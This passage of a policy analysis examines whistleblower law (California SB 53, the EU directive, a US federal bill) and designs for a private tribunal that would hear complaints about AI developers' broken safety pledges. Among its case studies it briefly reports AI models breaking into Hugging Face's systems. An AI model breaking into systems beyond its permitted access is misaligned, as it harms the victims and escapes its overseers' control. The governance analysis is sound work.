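The transparency rules are more useful for reporting broken pledges. They require a large developer to comply with its published safety framework and forbid it to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If a company skips a test that it promised in its framework, an employee who reports this doesn't have to show that skipping the test endangered anyone. But many pledges are in blog posts or speeches. A promise like OpenAI's to reserve a fifth of its computing power would be covered only if the framework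 included it, or if what the company said about it broke the rule against false or misleading statements.

The report must go to one of these recipients:

- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue and ask the court for an early order to stop it. If she was dismissed, for example, and shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is hard for a company to meet, and it could have helped in a case like the January dismissal if the law had covered the executive's concerns.

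The engineer at Tarn might not qualify, because she runs computers and does not assess risks. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It covers any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken a law, and SB 53 expressly preserves her right to use it. But the law, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), exempts an employer's rules protecting trade secrets and its actions against employees who break them. Tarn would probably argue that its computing budget is a trade secret.

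Contractors are not covered employees either. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Leaving contractors out is a serious gap, because they may be the first to notice a failure such as Anthropic's missing biological filters.

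### The European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, shareholders and former employees. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of breaches of the act.

The European Commission's whistleblower tool had opened the previous November. It takes reports in any EU language, and people can answer questions from the commission's AI Office through a secure inbox without giving their names. This would solve the main problem with non-contactable complainants in the British medicines scheme, and a private tribunal could easily copy it.

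The directive protects reports made through a company's internal channel or to a competent authority, and people may go to the authority first. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority failed to act in time on the person's report, or when the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

As in California, the report must be about a breach of the law. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a skipped safety test might well qualify, but breaking a promise to do more than the act requires might not. An employee in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but she might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

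### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate committee that received it the same day, and the bill had not become law by early December 2026.

The bill would let an employee complain to the Labor Department about retaliation, and sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Companies could not make employees sign away these rights. Like the California law, the bill would protect reports made to the government and within the company.

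In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn that it could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap would be a problem for safety pledges because SB 53 is a state law.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft that appeared in June 2026, is a wider proposal. It has sections on audits by independent verification organisations and on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

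### Would the law protect a complaint to a tribunal?

None of the laws in force names a private industry tribunal as a protected recipient.

| Law | Whom it protects | Protected recipients | A private tribunal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | No |
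| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Government and law enforcement agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Internal channels, competent authorities, the public in limited cases | Not as such, though it might run a company's internal channel |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, reached the same conclusion about the OpenAI dismissals. Nolan quotes him as saying that Californian law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but that he knows of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations.

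Reporting to both the attorney general and the tribunal would only partly protect the engineer. Tarn could not lawfully dismiss her for sending her evidence to the attorney general, but it could say it was dismissing her for sending a copy to the tribunal. Under SB 53, Tarn would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, though a signed confidentiality agreement and her email to the tribunal might be enough.

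In Europe, a tribunal might qualify another way, by running a developer's internal reporting channel. The directive allows an outside body to do this, and an employee's report through that channel would count as internal. The tribunal would still need the developer's agreement to use the same facts in a published case.

The surest solution would be a new law that named the tribunal as a protected recipient. Until one passed, member companies could sign a contract that forbids retaliation and exempts complaints to the tribunal from confidentiality agreements. The contract would do little unless employees could enforce these terms themselves. It could also bar a company from cancelling a complainant's earned shares or excluding her from share sales. The garment factory Accord shows that a private scheme can enforce a ban on retaliation, at least with the buyers' support.

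### What developers promise their own staff

SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

Some developers had already promised more than this in some respects. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and tells employees they may go to government agencies. That month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect staff from retaliation if they reported possible breaches of it. Reports about the officer responsible for the policy could go to the board. Anthropic also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people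 from raising safety concerns publicly.

Anthropic's promise covered breaches of its policy even if they were legal, which is closer to the coverage a tribunal would need. But permission to criticise a company doesn't include permission to hand over its documents, and neither developer promised to protect an employee who gave confidential evidence to a private body.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI developers, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have since agreed to tell staff about their policies every year and not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the competent authorities. The code does not mention private tribunals.

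An internal reporting channel can let a company correct a mistake quickly without exposing trade secrets. But the company investigates itself, and employees who distrust its leaders have little reason to use the channel. The company can also rewrite a voluntary non-retaliation policy, just as it can rewrite a safety pledge.

### Do rewards bring insiders forward?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, 7 per cent.

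Those employees often suffered for reporting. In 82 per cent of cases where the employee's name was public, the employee said they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

The three economists tested the effect of money by comparing health care with other industries. Health companies sell a great deal to the government, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf. They usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent elsewhere.

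Rewards may not explain all of this large difference. Health care fraud often involves false bills, which many ordinary employees handle, whereas a few senior people can hide an accounting fraud. The study also covers only discovered frauds, and the same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered.

In 2014, British financial regulators told Parliament that they had found no evidence that rewards for whistleblowers increased the number or quality of reports. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos later found evidence that rewards do both, in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using differences in how American appeals courts interpreted the False Claims Act. Stronger financial incentives led insiders to file more lawsuits, and a larger share of them were settled. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

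An AI tribunal would have trouble paying comparable rewards. The government can recover the dollar value of a false bill, but a skipped safety test usually has no such value. SB 53 offers no reward. If it paid 30 per cent of its maximum penalty of $1 million, an insider would receive $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo had at stake. The British medicines tribunal charges at most £14,000 for a breach, which would not cover much of a lawyer's bill.

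Compensating employees for their losses would cost less than rewarding them, because the tribunal would pay only when a company retaliated. Members could contribute to a fund for complainants' legal costs and lost wages. Kokotajlo and the people who signed the 2024 letter spoke out without any prospect of payment, so protection from financial ruin may matter more to employees like them than a reward.

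### The case for confidentiality

AI developers have secrets to protect. A description of a training method could save a rival months of work, and a diagram of the company's network could help someone steal a model. Evidence about a safeguard may reveal how to get around it. An employee who sends such material to an outside body cannot be sure how well that body will protect it. A tribunal that held documents from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

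Insiders can also be wrong, as Tarn's engineer would be if the company's broader definition of safety work were correct. An employee facing dismissal might file a complaint to make the dismissal look like retaliation. Frequent leaks could make managers less willing to discuss risks in writing. OpenAI defended the October dismissals partly by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust". Bullock, who had no firm opinion on those dismissals, thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups.

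These are good reasons to restrict what an insider may send and to whom, but not to forbid all contact with a tribunal. The 2024 letter accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. California exempts whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general from its public records law, and a tribunal could likewise keep complaints confidential and publish only its findings. The tribunal would also need staff who did not work for rival developers, and secure rooms where they could read the most sensitive records without taking copies.

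Tribunals should screen complaints because some may be mistaken. SB 53 requires reasonable cause, which protects an honest employee who turns out to be wrong but not one who invents an accusation. A tribunal could use the same test and accept a first complaint that only describes the records and where to find them, without including any documents. The engineer could then name Tarn's scheduling system and leave the tribunal to request the totals. She would disclose far less, but the tribunal would need the power to make Tarn answer.

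## Testing each kind of complainant against the known AI cases

The engineer at Tarn could tell a tribunal where to look, but somebody would still have to file a complaint and prove it. Five of the ten real cases, each of which came to light in a different way, help to show who could have done so:

- Staff knew that OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting far less computing power than the company had promised.
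- Anyone could see that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.
- Hugging Face suffered a break-in by OpenAI's models.
- METR, which had access to internal data, found that Anthropic had given a fuller account in private than in public of how much AI was speeding up its research.
- Anthropic itself reported that its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations.

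The table is based on a hypothetical tribunal that existed at the time and that all three companies had joined. Anyone could complain for free, and the company had to answer in writing, but the tribunal could not make the company produce records. The table applies the five questions about knowledge, standing, willingness, proof and settlement, and gives the first obstacle that would probably have stopped each complaint before the facts became public. "None" means the complaint would have reached a decision. No tribunal has heard any of these cases, so every entry is an inference.

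| Case | Rival developers | Public, including victims | Campaign groups | Tribunal's own staff | Insiders | Obstacle once the facts were public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computing power | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Willingness | Proof |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Willingness | None | None | None | Willingness | (Public from the start) |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Proof or settlement |
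| Anthropic: speed of research | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Proof | Proof |
| Anthropic: missing filters | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge | None |

Lack of knowledge stops 18 of the 25 complaints, and no rule on standing could have rescued those. (The cases were picked for variety, so the count can't show how common each obstacle is.)

### The cells that decide the matter

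The missing Google report is the only case that leads to decisions, and the only one where standing matters before the facts come out. If the tribunal heard only people affected by a breach, neither the public nor the campaign groups could bring the case, because a missing report harms nobody in particular. The tribunal's staff could still open it themselves if one of them kept a list of release dates.

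An open rule would also bring in many weak complaints. Software can now compare every system card with every safety framework and write a plausible complaint about each apparent mismatch. These complaints would be harder to handle than the thousands that IPSO received through Newscord, because they would concern different promises and so could not be merged into one case. But the tribunal could run the same comparison first, publish the results and explain why it dropped the mismatches it thought harmless. It could then require complainants to quote the promise, state the fact that contradicts it and say what the tribunal had missed.

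In the computing power case, the important complainants are insiders. About six people knew enough to talk to a reporter, and one of them might have filed a complaint with a tribunal that protected their names. The complaint would probably have failed for lack of proof, because the sources are not known to have supplied any documents and OpenAI could have replied that it meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year.

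AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) says employees are much better than regulators at detecting risks, because outsiders rarely understand the technology or the culture of the companies that build it. The table only partly supports this, since insiders had the relevant knowledge in two of the four hidden cases. In the other two, OpenAI's staff learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, and Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months before the company fixed the problem.

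Hugging Face had the strongest claim to be heard under any rule on standing, but at first it could not have named the respondent. Once OpenAI had identified its models, campaigners could have filed a complaint about the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, but they lacked the evidence to prove that the models had reached it. If Hugging Face had filed instead and then accepted compensation, its complaint might have ended before the tribunal decided whether the models had reached that level. A tribunal could avoid this by letting a campaign group take over a case when the victim settles.

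METR doesn't fit any of the table's columns. Anthropic had agreed to the terms on which METR saw the evidence about the company's research, but METR had no tribunal to take that evidence to. Even with a tribunal, a complaint might have failed, because Anthropic had said only that it "intends" its risk reports to be candid.

Open standing becomes more useful once somebody has revealed the facts. After Anthropic's admission about its filters, for example, any reader could have used the company's report as evidence in a complaint. The people who first reveal a breach often can't or won't file, so a tribunal needs to accept complaints from people who read about it.

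### Would rival developers file?

Rivals bring most of NAD's cases, but none of their complaints in the table leads to a decision. They knew Google's report was missing, and some were in a weak position to object. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report while Google's was still missing, and xAI had so far published only a draft of its promised safety framework.

The Hugging Face case shows the danger of a counter-complaint even more clearly. If Anthropic had filed a complaint against OpenAI right after the facts came out, it would soon have had to explain three break-ins by its own models. Developers use similar methods and face similar pressure to release models quickly, so a company that finds a weakness in a competitor's safeguards has reason to worry about its own.

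A developer may also prefer to copy a rival's breach rather than complain about it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the market gives others an incentive to follow. A complaint would cost money and might restore a standard that the complainant would rather drop.

Rivals do have some reason to want a ruling. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released. Such a company needs to know whether its competitors are keeping their promises. But if the tribunal ruled that a competitor had dropped a safeguard, the company might use the ruling as an excuse to drop its own. The tribunal would therefore have to order the competitor to restore the safeguard, as well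 as find a breach.

Rivals' best qualification is their expertise, since another developer's engineers could judge a disputed safety test better than almost anyone. Some of them may even have worked at the company that ran it. The Straits Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, had previously worked at OpenAI. Rivals may therefore know more about each other's internal work than the table assumes. They probably couldn't use much of this knowledge, because a complaint based on what a new employee remembers from a previous job would risk a lawsuit over trade secrets.

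AI companies are willing to criticise each other in public. In September 2026, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. That accusation was about who should write the rules, whereas a complaint would have to allege that a particular company had broken one of its promises, which is riskier and easier to disprove.

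A company like Cohere might still be the rival most likely to file, since it is not in the group of three planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. For Cohere to file, the tribunal would have to accept complaints from non-members. Requiring Cohere to join first would be fairer to the respondent, which could then file a counter-complaint, but would probably discourage Cohere from filing.

Large developers could also use complaints against small ones. According to 李, some people fear that the Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. The British medicines tribunal discourages weak complaints between companies by charging the loser, and an AI tribunal could do the same. It should also make sure that only a finding, never a complaint alone, can delay a competitor's product. If filing a complaint could hold up a release by even a month,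 rivals would have a strong reason to file before every major launch.

### Four ways to let somebody else file

In the computing power case, the people who knew about the shortfall were afraid to file a complaint, though others would gladly have filed one if they had known. A tribunal could deal with this by letting one person provide the information and another file the complaint.

No proposal published by early December 2026 appears to describe a tribunal that would hear complaints about AI safety pledges. The body outlined in *Who Can Say No?* is similar in some ways, but nobody would bring cases to it. Its members would come from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, a field with mature accountability practices such as public health, and a sector that uses AI.

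The four designs below therefore combine rules from existing schemes with proposals for auditing AI developers. The table's judgments about powers and failures are inferences.

| Design | Documents | Interviews | Ban on retaliation | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tribunal opens a case from a confidential tip | Power to demand them from the company | With enough employees to hide the source | Must protect anyone the company wrongly suspects | The tribunal ignores the tip, or its questions expose the source |
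| A campaign group or union files for an insider | The same power, since the group will seldom have any | With the insider, arranged through the group | Must cover contact with the group | The company treats that contact as a leak |
| The company has to report itself | Needed to check what it knew and when | With staff who handled the problem | Must cover staff who raise it internally | The company doesn't look, or decides it broke nothing |
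| An outside reviewer refers a case | Access guaranteed by contract | In private, with the whole team concerned | Must cover what staff tell the reviewer | The reviewer wants to keep the client, or the company ends the access |

### A tip that becomes the tribunal's own case

If the tribunal files in its own name, the insider doesn't have to prove anything, and the company can't end the case by paying her to withdraw. In Tarn's case, the severance offer would not have ended the proceedings.

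The European Commission's AI Office already has most of what this design requires. Its anonymous whistleblower tool accepts supporting documents and lets people track their reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. A tip can therefore be useful even if it only describes where the evidence is. A voluntary tribunal would have comparable powers only if developers granted them by contract.

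The tribunal could reveal its source with its first question. If it suddenly asked Tarn for a year's totals from the scheduling system, Tarn would guess that one of the fifteen people with access had talked. Homewood and colleagues describe a kind of review in which the assessor tests a random selection of a company's safety procedures. A tribunal that made random checks all year could hide the one prompted by the engineer's tip among them. This would take many checks, and some would waste the tribunal's and the companies' time.

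The contract should also forbid the company from trying to identify the source. A ban on retaliation alone does not stop managers from searching access logs, and a search may frighten others who are considering sending a tip.

The design relies heavily on the tribunal's willingness to act, because nobody outside would know if it ignored a tip. IPSO has hardly used its own powers of this kind. A tribunal could publish the number of tips it receives and let an independent referee read those it closes. The source could also ask for a review through an anonymous inbox like the AI Office's.

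### A group that files for an insider

A campaign group does not depend on the company for its income. It can answer the tribunal's questions, appeal against a refusal and keep a case going for years. It can also protest publicly if the tribunal does nothing, which someone who sends a confidential tip cannot safely do.

Supplying evidence is harder. Suppose an insider tells a group that OpenAI's safety team is getting a small fraction of its promised computing power, and the group files a complaint. OpenAI denies the claim. The group can't produce its source, and OpenAI can fairly object to a ruling based on a witness it can't question. NAD would refuse to consider evidence that the respondent couldn't see.

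The tribunal could use the insider's account only to decide which records to demand, and base its ruling on those records. Its staff could interview her in private, with the group's lawyer present, to check that she exists and is in a position to know. The company would then have to respond to evidence from its own records, so her identity would matter much less.

If an insider sends secrets through a campaign group, they could leak from there too. A small organisation is unlikely to protect a description of a new model's weaknesses as well as the developer does. The insider should therefore tell the group which promise she thinks the company has broken and what kind of record would show it, and give the technical details only to the tribunal. The group may find this frustrating, especially if it also has to keep quiet until the ruling.

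The members' contract would have to allow employees to contact such a group, and companies would resist naming one that campaigns against them. They might accept a union more easily. Where staff have no union, the tribunal could appoint a few independent lawyers to file complaints for them. These lawyers would be bound by strict secrecy rules and have no interest in publicity.

### A duty to self-report

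The missing filters are the best argument for requiring companies to report their own breaches, because no outsider seems to have known about them. Such a requirement would be stronger than Anthropic's existing policy, under which it "may" tell the public about serious violations. The tribunal could set a deadline, such as 15 days after an employee first tells a manager about a possible breach.

The duty should cover possible breaches as well as certain ones. In the case about the speed of its research, Anthropic did not think in August that it had crossed its threshold, so if the duty covered only breaches it accepted, it would have had nothing to report. The rules could also require a company to tell the tribunal whenever an evaluator with access disagreed with it about whether a model had crossed a threshold. METR's disagreement with Anthropic would then have reached the tribunal automatically.

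A company's lawyers might object that a report to the tribunal could also be evidence that the company had broken the law, because SB 53 makes a developer's published framework legally binding, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and failed to respond properly could help to establish negligence in a later court case. A company worried about liability would therefore be safest if it avoided looking for problems.

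A private tribunal can't promise companies protection from prosecutors, but it can encourage them to report their own breaches by imposing a light penalty for a breach they report promptly and a heavy one for a breach they knew about and hid. To apply the heavy penalty, it would need the power to read internal messages and interview staff. Without that power, a self-reporting rule would mostly attract companies that would have been honest anyway.

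British legislators have not been satisfied with voluntary reports either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps to fill in AI regulation, including mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers.

### A reviewer who can refer a case

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to the last design, in which an outside reviewer with access to a company's records may refer a possible breach to the tribunal. Homewood and colleagues give the most detailed published account of how such reviews could work, although they do not propose a tribunal. They want an independent party to check whether a developer is following its own safety framework, and would leave the quality of the framework to a different review.

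They set out three versions, which vary in cost and intrusiveness:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluator | An accounting firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal reports, process documents and staff interviews | Also operational messages, system logs and tests of models |
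| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a failure | No delay to any work | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would probably have missed that Anthropic's filters were off, because a setting on one group of accounts is unlikely to appear in board minutes. The comprehensive version would have had a decent chance of catching it. The filters were off for eleven months, so a yearly review on a random date would have had an eleven in twelve chance of falling within that period, but the reviewer would still have had to think of testing the contractors' platforms.

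A breach of OpenAI's promise on computing power would have been harder to catch. The promise appeared in an announcement, so a reviewer who checked only the safety framework would have had no reason to look at it. The Superalignment team also lasted only ten months, so a reviewer might have found little to object to in the second month, and the team would have been gone by the twelfth. A tribunal could cover these cases by having reviewers check every public safety pledge and ordering an extra review when a company closes a safety team.

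The vagueness of the promise is a separate problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each commitment into yes-or-no checks for a reviewer. For OpenAI's promise, these might have included whether the company had written down how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, whether it had written down how much it would provide each year, and whether each quarter's budget matched. Writing such checks takes work, and rigid ones can become outdated. But if a company had to agree on the checks when it made a promise, it could not choose the most convenient meaning later.

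Some choices would remain hard to check. Martino Lena argues that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The proposed remedy is a public list of the types of choice developers make. They would have to disclose what they chose for each type, but would still be free to choose as they liked. This would help a reviewer spot a team that stopped testing as soon as the results looked good.

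Interviews may help insiders more than any other part of the design. If a reviewer privately interviews all fifteen people who can open Tarn's scheduling system, the engineer only has to answer a question, and her employer has told her to attend. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. But they warn that staff may keep quiet to protect their pay or their colleagues, or because they have signed confidentiality agreements. They recommend that companies specify what employees should share with reviewers.

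Reviewers can leak secrets too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. They suggest reading rooms, escorts and a log of every file the reviewer opens. The referral design limits this risk because the reviewer can examine dangerous material on the company's premises and send the tribunal only a description of the suspected breach. The tribunal would need to see the material only if the company disputed the facts.

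Under their proposal, the company would still decide how much of the review to disclose. For referrals to work, the contract would have to let the reviewer go to the tribunal without the company's permission. The six companies that signed the White House commitments have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, though Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A right of referral would be easier to include now, before the companies sign the contracts.

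### When the developers pay the bill

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to refer it to a tribunal. Homewood and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest in markets with few large clients, and AI has only six leading developers. An evaluator that also sells the company other services has even more to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep and secure access to non-public information. This would end the practice of companies "grading their own homework", but the auditors would still need to be paid, so they could face the same pressure.

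The tribunal would face the same difficulty. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026, he wrote that its money would probably come mostly from industry, because it would need expensive staff and computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies whose debt they rated. It recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment.

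A tribunal could apply the same principle by collecting a fixed levy several years in advance and using it to appoint the reviewers itself. Tarn would then pay for its review but could not choose the reviewer or withhold the fee. FINRA, the brokers' regulator on which the Standards Authority is modelled, also requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time, so a public majority does not guarantee independence.

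Experts are scarce as well as expensive. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has reportedly been considered as a scientific adviser to the Standards Authority, though the planners may not have approached everyone they considered. If she advised the body that received METR's referrals, a developer could reasonably question whether anyone independent was judging the case. The tribunal would need panel members who had no part in the review.

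Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial crises that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Deciding whether companies have kept their own promises is fairly narrow, but it still requires access, which AI developers now mostly grant at their own discretion. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). A tribunal's contract could treat such a refusal as a breach in itself, as the garment factory Accord does when a factory shuts out an investigator.
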